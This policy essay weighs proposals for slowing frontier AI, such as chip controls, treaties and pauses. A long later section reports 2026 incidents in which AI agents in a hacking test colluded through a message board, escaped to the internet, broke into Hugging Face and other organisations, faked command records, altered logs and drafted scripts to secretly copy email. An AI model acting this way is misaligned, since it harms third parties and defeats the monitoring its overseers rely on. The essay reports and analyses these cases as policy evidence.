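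Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If a critical level is *T* years away at today's pace, slowing to a fraction *s* of that pace puts it *T*/*s* years away. If the level is two years away, gaining one year requires slowing to two thirds of the current pace, and gaining two requires halving it. On METR's central estimate, the pace of progress at Anthropic had recently doubled, so halving it would only undo that acceleration. If the level is one year away, gaining two years requires slowing to a third of the current pace.

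Anthropic's first commitment is far smaller than that. A follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary measures, including a promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this promise hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extreme danger. Six waits would then delay progress by at most 84 days, and by less if researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step.

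Häggström also objects in principle to slowing down instead of stopping. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who cannot see the edge has to stop. The comparison assumes that developers would get no warning before going over the edge. If they would get some warning, slowing down would give them more time to stop, and Amodei's approach makes more sense.

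### Christiano's case for slowing now in order to stop later

Paul Christiano, who defined slow takeoff in terms of economic growth, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, while stressing that he spoke only for himself. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and nobody can stop them.

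His argument for acting now relies on what would happen during a rapid acceleration. It has four steps:

1. AI may soon do most AI research. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.
2. At some point in such an acceleration, developers would probably become unable to control their systems, and would need to stop.
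3. They might not be able to. Spies could steal the model or the methods behind it, and a company whose secrets had leaked would gain little by stopping, since the thief could continue.
4. Companies should therefore pause improvements in algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets, and can assess risks well enough to notice when things go wrong.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also reports from his second lecture that a shutdown needs many people to cooperate, and that AI systems might disrupt their efforts to agree.

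Christiano's evidence for the first step includes a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that, by his figures, AI did under 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by November. He also cited a surge of mathematical results in October, which he thought surpassed the previous decade's. These improvements are large, but they are in work with fairly clear standards of success. METR found models weaker where research requires judgement.

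His probabilities deserve less weight than his reasoning, as he says. He has no quantitative model or reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticize such numbers for the same reason. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. By November he thought the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and compared the fastest possible development to a coin flip.

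The third step would matter even if superintelligence were ten years away, because a country that cannot keep a dangerous model secret cannot decide when to release it. But the proposed pause could last a very long time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), doubts that anyone could protect a model from a hostile state once it runs on several companies' cloud servers around the world. He thinks a model kept inside one company has at least some chance of staying secure. If he is right, waiting until models are secure would mean not widely deploying the most capable ones.

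A pause could also come too early to win support. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil. Its subtitle is the remark that if we pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd suggests working out the details of a slowdown now, so that a plan is ready when politicians want one.

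### What an international body would do

Aguirre thinks a national ban would mostly move AGI development abroad. Proposals for international bodies usually copy one of two existing organisations with very different jobs.

An AI inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would count chips and check large training runs, and would depend on powerful states to act on what it found. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. States declare their material, and inspectors compare it with the records, using seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot force a state to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

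CERN, the European physics laboratory, builds accelerators that no single member could easily afford. A "CERN for AI" would pool money, computing power and staff. Joop's *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen* recommends one for middle powers, which could use it to do safety research and take part in verification. Such a project would struggle to compete with the leading companies. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an English version of the same article, gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

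In 2025, an expert panel chaired by Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project recommended several measures to former presidents of the UN General Assembly. An AGI observatory would track progress and warn governments. A certification system would set standards for secure and trustworthy AGI. Under a framework convention, countries would agree on general aims and negotiate specific duties later, as they did for the climate. Countries signed the climate convention in 1992 and adopted its first binding targets in 1997, which took effect in 2005. At that pace, an AGI convention signed in 2027 would have its first binding rules in force in 2040. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, but neither can restrict AI development.

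Also in 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. Red lines need less agreement than a full set of rules, because governments only have to agree on what is intolerable. Yet a month before the deadline, Kokotajlo and Erdil were still discussing a global treaty as something for the future. The United States and China had agreed in November 2024, before the campaign, not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, which is the nearest thing to a red line between the two leading powers. Most leading companies have set their own danger thresholds, but according to The Korea Times, these have no common benchmark.

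Talks between the US and China have covered financial stability and misuse by criminals. After the two presidents met in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. China calls the talks simply an AI dialogue. The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other, but it does not restrict either country's development of AI.

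### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. It argues that a state that saw a rival about to gain control of superintelligence would sabotage the project to avoid being dominated, first through spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and if necessary by bombing data centres. Since every major power could do this to the others, none could expect to win a race. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compares it to nuclear deterrence. It recommends that states make the threat clear, build data centres away from cities and agree on inspections, so that an attack is less likely to start a wider war.

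Nuclear deterrence depends on events that everyone can recognise, such as a missile launch, but progress towards superintelligence has no equivalent. A decisive improvement might be a few lines of code, and a government relying on poor intelligence could bomb an ordinary data centre or miss the project that mattered. A state that feared sabotage might also hide its work, which would make inspections harder. Aguirre expects that, in a similar scenario, rivals destroying each other's capacity to race would mean catastrophic war, because each side would believe its survival was at stake. The threat could still give states a reason to negotiate.

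### Checking compliance through chips

Most proposals for verification start from hardware. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, whereas advanced chips are expensive, scarce and very hard to manufacture. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, compares them to enriched uranium, with the advantage that manufacturers can build controls into them, much as phone makers already do to disable stolen phones:

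- A chip can report its location, and stop working if someone moves it.
- It can connect only to other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- It can run for a set number of operations and then need a new licence. A regulator could switch off a model by refusing to renew.

Larger forbidden projects would be more visible. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a training run uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

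| Operations in training | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ (Aguirre's limit) | about 320,000 | 450 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | about 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's limit) | about 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

A site that uses 450 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company. One that uses 0.45 megawatts uses as much electricity as a few hundred homes and could fit inside an ordinary building. This is why MIRI's draft covers groups of chips as small as sixteen H100s, which would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

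These checks would have several gaps. Companies have already sold millions of chips without the new controls, and smugglers could move some of them. A developer could spread training over many small sites, though this would be less efficient. Inspectors who count operations may not know what the operations were for. Reinforcement learning, for example, consists largely of a model generating text, so it can look much like serving customers. The checks would also not cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

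Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they do the thresholds in current laws. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Chip controls might therefore work for several years but not indefinitely, unless governments also restricted research. Restrictions on research are far harder to verify, since researchers need few chips to come up with new ideas, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to nonproliferation apply most strongly to them.

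### Rivals who do not stop

Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each AI company fears losing customers, investors and staff if it slows down first. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for new DNA techniques, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI companies are in Boeing's position because they compete for profits.

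A government can impose one rule on all its own companies, but not on a foreign state. Whether a state should race depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose two countries each value leading in AI at 10 units and falling behind at −10, and a catastrophe lowers each country's result by 100. If both race or both slow down, each has an equal chance of leading. In the high-risk case, the chance of catastrophe is 30% if both race, 28% if one does and 5% if neither does. In the low-risk case, each chance is a tenth as large. The table gives one country's expected result.

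| Perceived risk | Its choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Slow down | −5 | −35 |
| High | Race | −21 | −30 |
| Low | Slow down | −0.5 | −12.5 |
| Low | Race | 7 | −3 |

When the risk from AGI is low, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so a treaty would need strong penalties. When the risk is high, a country does best by matching its rival. It would prefer to slow down if even 25% confident that the rival would too, and verification might provide that confidence. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that persuading governments of the danger may help a treaty as much as designing better inspections.

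Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems persuaded by Amodei's proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

The Chinese complaint has some basis in Amodei's plan, which would restrict exports of advanced chips to China so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. A lead makes it safer for American companies to slow down, but measures to protect the lead can make China less willing to slow down too. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, written about an earlier Amodei essay, calls this the security dilemma, in which each side sees the other's defensive measures as aggression. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*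 argues that rules written by rich countries alone are unlikely to win the cooperation they need. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about how soon superintelligence might come, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty.

Mowshowitz thinks the fear of being overtaken is greatly exaggerated, even if the top American laboratories paused for a substantial period, and worries more about theft. By The Korea Times' figures, the United States has five times China's computing power. If China's computing power quadrupled each year, it would reach the present American level in about 14 months. Computing power is a crude measure of the lead, since Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are only a few months behind the best.

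### Who would control the limits

If chips need licences to keep running, a government that issues them could switch off a competitor's or critic's models. The few organisations allowed to do advanced research would also gain an advantage over everyone else. An international body could spread this power more widely, but the countries that make and own the chips would probably dominate it.

Aguirre thinks the present course is more dangerous, and expects it to give a handful of private companies more power than many states. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who recently completed a doctorate at MIT, told Shapira (2026) that the ability to govern AI well may be scarcer than the technical tools for managing its risks. Weak institutions are a reason both not to hand AGI to companies and not to trust a powerful regulator. Limits that apply equally to everyone, including governments' own projects,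 would be safer than licences for a chosen few, though military programmes are the hardest to inspect.

### Lost benefits

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the hosts discussed how much an 18-month pause would set back cancer treatment. Rodriguez replies that people could keep using today's models, which have barely begun to change science and medicine. This is true, but a more capable system might find a cure that today's models cannot.

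About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would immediately prevent half of these deaths, which is very optimistic, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. Even counting only people already born, the delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. People who accept even a fraction of Christiano's estimates will find a reduction that large easy to believe, while people who think such estimates have no basis will see the delay as accepting certain deaths for a speculative benefit.

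Even if countries slowed AI development, the economy could still change quickly. Kokotajlo's "AI 2040: Plan A", which he discussed with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), proposes a US-China agreement to build superintelligence gradually, share power widely and keep each step reversible. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports that under this plan the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan would therefore offer little protection to people who mainly fear losing their jobs.

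### The jump when a pause ends

If a pause stops large training runs but not the production of chips, unused capacity builds up. Suppose the computation available for one run quadruples each year. After a two-year pause, a developer could immediately train a model with 16 times as much computation as the last one. If algorithms had also become three times as efficient each year, the effective increase would be 144-fold. Developers would skip the models in between, from which they might have learned about mistakes, and several rivals could make the jump at the same time.

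This is a good objection to a short pause on training alone. It is weaker against proposals that also limit chips or research, and demand for chips might fall if nobody could use them for larger models. Regulators could also lift a limit in stages. If they doubled the permitted computation every three months, developers would take a year to reach the 16-fold increase, with time to test models at each stage. But regulators would have to enforce the limit throughout that year, when every developer already owned the chips to exceed it.

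## Whether warnings come in time and whether guardrails hold

In the worked model above, it makes sense for a government to delay making rules only if it is likely to get a usable warning first. People who disagreed about that likelihood had few real cases to examine until 2026, when there were dozens, most involving AI agents that escaped from test environments. Events that year also showed how AI companies act when keeping a safety promise requires a sacrifice.

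A warning is useful only if someone notices it, understands it and acts on it before serious harm occurs. In the best-documented case of 2026, people noticed the warning but did not understand it or act on it in time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave each other messages and a way onto the internet, where they looked for answers.

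METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. An experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release was responsible for most of the activity.

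The break-in did not even help the agents pass the test. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they continued because a published description of the test suggested that the scorer would reject such answers. In fact, OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found its answer.

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
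|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting online |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert led OpenAI to take the affected software offline |
| 7 July | Testing resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board |
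| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems started an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI had a first sign more than six weeks before the attack and a specific alert two weeks before it. Once the break-in began, the company took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face that same day and the public the next day, so nearly all the delay was in detection.

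### Why the early signs did not stop it

OpenAI had foreseen part of the danger. It ran the test in isolation to prevent uncontrolled network activity, and its researchers had known for a decade that systems trained on rewards can find unintended ways to earn them. But it had not expected that agents that were supposed to work separately would cooperate.

Staff noticed the early signs, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. On 27 June, the responders worked out that agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. A week later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or why it mattered. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. California's attorney general alleges in his lawsuit that the company disregarded earlier warnings and did not catch the attack itself,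 according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

The agents had also left readable evidence of the attack. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI later ran the automated review system from its products over records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company could probably have caught the agents with this system, but it was not using it on its internal tests.

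Future agents may be harder to follow. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false records because agents were testing ways to appear to run one command while running another. These attempts were easy to spot. Agents also altered some activity logs, though not the ones used for the investigators' transcripts, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

Much of this account depends on OpenAI's investigation of itself. The outside team had three members and spent a total of six days at the company, according to METR's text, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. The team took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates its review covered, and the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards and its response. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report wanted investigators to have the access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash,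 by law if companies would not grant it.

### Other incidents in 2026

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases in which agents left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed these cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July. The company had set up some of its tests wrongly. The breaches went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest one about three months after it happened.

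YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that Australia began a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. OpenAI also revealed in September that its agents had accessed data from US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

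In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It found these cases by reviewing old records, which can prevent a repeat but comes too late for the organisations affected.

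Two other cases come closer to being useful warnings. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but is not sure. Nobody was hurt, and developers now have a specific side effect of training to look for.

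The other comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. According to Cross, it found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Such tests can reveal a tendency before it causes serious harm, though running them on the live internet carries some risk.

### When OpenAI held back

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used the time to tighten security and had teams of agents try to break out.

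The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it restarted training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

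This was a much stronger response than in July, when OpenAI restarted its tests two days after taking the compromised software offline. But outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs work. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

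OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No law required the company to hold the model back. This is the year's best evidence that a safety standard can hold up under commercial pressure.

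The 11-day training pause is weaker evidence because it was so short. If time horizons double every 131 days, the pause lasted about 8% of one doubling period. A company that accepts an 11-day delay might not accept a six-month one, especially if competitors kept going.

### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's Preparedness team

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a new policy. Under that policy, the company would no longer halt development for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

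Anthropic changed its policy openly instead of breaking it. But the new condition removes the promise to pause in a close race, which is when keeping it would be hardest. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. If that argument is right, though, voluntary promises to pause are unreliable from any company with a close competitor, however sincere its leaders are.

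The evidence is more ambiguous about the disputed break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times dated the change to the end of July, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. In its denial, quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

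According to Constantin, neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams now handle the separate risks. The sides disagree about whether this still counts as a Preparedness team. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that the team's head moved to work on self-improving AI, and that OpenAI had dissolved three other groups concerned with long-term risks in the previous two years.

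OpenAI rated Astra Critical about a month after the reported reorganisation, so somebody was still applying its framework. The reorganisation may matter more for dangers that no single team can see in full. In the Hugging Face case, one team saw the first signs in May, and the people handling the July outage did not know what those signs meant. That kind of failure seems more likely without a central group responsible for catastrophic risk.

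### The US political response

President Trump still opposes most binding rules. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), he has encouraged "self-policing" by an industry he considers an engine of the stock market. In March, the White House asked Congress for laws on children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI, none of which concerns loss of control.

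His administration has also opposed state rules proposed by Republicans. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Keith writes that its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

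Public opinion has moved away from the administration. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. By the November elections, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though the question combined the two issues. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, but some of them may have cared more about electricity bills than about rogue agents.

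Democrats won both houses of Congress. Two groups funded largely by the technology industry took opposite sides of the AI debate in the election. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

These success rates are a poor measure of support for either position, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted only competitive races and included groups funded by the cryptocurrency industry. The side these groups supported lost nine of the first twelve races called. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so this count is also an imperfect measure of opinion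 on AI.

In December, Congress had many proposals but had not agreed on what a final law should contain. The table shows four of these proposals, based on Crowell & Moring's descriptions.

| Proposal | Main effect |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports and independent audits; the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut down their systems; the Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
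| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators are liable when their agents hack someone |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a safety agency exists |

In September, Senate negotiators discussed a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

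Emergency powers help only if officials know there is an emergency. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended, so the Commerce Secretary could not have stopped it. A duty to report might have helped more if it had covered the escapes of May and June.

A veto would be hard to override. Lau and colleagues give Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes two thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, a bill would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans do want limits on AI, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. The caucus plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

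### Two readings of the incidents

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", meaning an incident that reveals a danger before it is too late to act. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI's failures become visible while they are still manageable. Supporters of that view can point out that OpenAI then monitored its agents more closely, stopped training when another one got out, gave outside researchers access and searched its records for earlier cases. Voters and members of Congress also took notice within months.

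Others think the detection was luck. Agents set off the alert on 19 July by breaking into OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for stolen credentials to be revoked and found they already had been. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have kept running the test.

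The attack would probably have been discovered even without luck. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion on its own, and its investigators had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal servers, so they might well have traced the attack within a few weeks. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team. The Indian organisations whose systems AI models entered seem to have noticed nothing, and a small hospital probably wouldn't notice either.

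The sceptics' stronger argument is that the response was voluntary. OpenAI decided when to pause, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough, and there is no federal AI safety law that it would have broken by deciding otherwise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out that the failures so far have happened in cyberspace but could easily occur in financial markets, where a mistake might spread before anyone could reverse it. If Christiano is right about how fast AI could accelerate, there may also be less time between a warning and a disaster.

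On balance, the events of 2026 are good evidence that today's AI systems show dangerous behaviour before they can do enormous damage. They are much weaker evidence that companies will act on the first signs. OpenAI saw such signs in May and still let its agents reach another company's servers in July. It responded better in September, but that was after intense public scrutiny, which may not last.

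### Evidence that would favour either reading

METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Logs that included near misses would show how often developers catch a problem before it reaches anyone else, and whether they are getting faster. In the Hugging Face case, 55 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and OpenAI's first attempts to contain the attack. If the typical delay fell to a few hours, detection would be much harder to attribute to luck.

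Even a log of every known incident would leave out those nobody found. Biologists have the same problem when they count fish, and they estimate how many they missed from the overlap between two catches. Suppose a developer's own review finds 60 escapes, outsiders independently find 20, and 15 are on both lists. The developer has found three quarters of the outsiders' cases, so it has probably found about three quarters of all escapes. That would make the total about 80, including about 15 that neither group found.

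If only 3 escapes were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 400, with more than 300 undiscovered. These numbers are invented, and the method tends to underestimate the total when conspicuous escapes are easier for everyone to find. Still, a government could make this comparison if companies had to report every escape and victims had somewhere to report intrusions. A small overlap would support the view that the known cases were discovered by chance.

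To learn whether guardrails hold under competition, we would need to see a company keep to one when doing so was very expensive. For example, a developer whose best model failed a safety test might delay its release for six months and lose customers to a competitor. Two or three such cases would be good evidence that voluntary commitments can work. If companies instead rewrote their thresholds whenever a model reached them, the case for binding rules would be stronger.

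OpenAI's next release may be a small test of this. Inc. Russia reports that the release date of GPT-6.2 Astra is uncertain, though OpenAI has not linked any delay to the incidents. If OpenAI publishes the new model's results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, and lets outsiders repeat the tests, people will be able to see whether the model improved or the standard changed.
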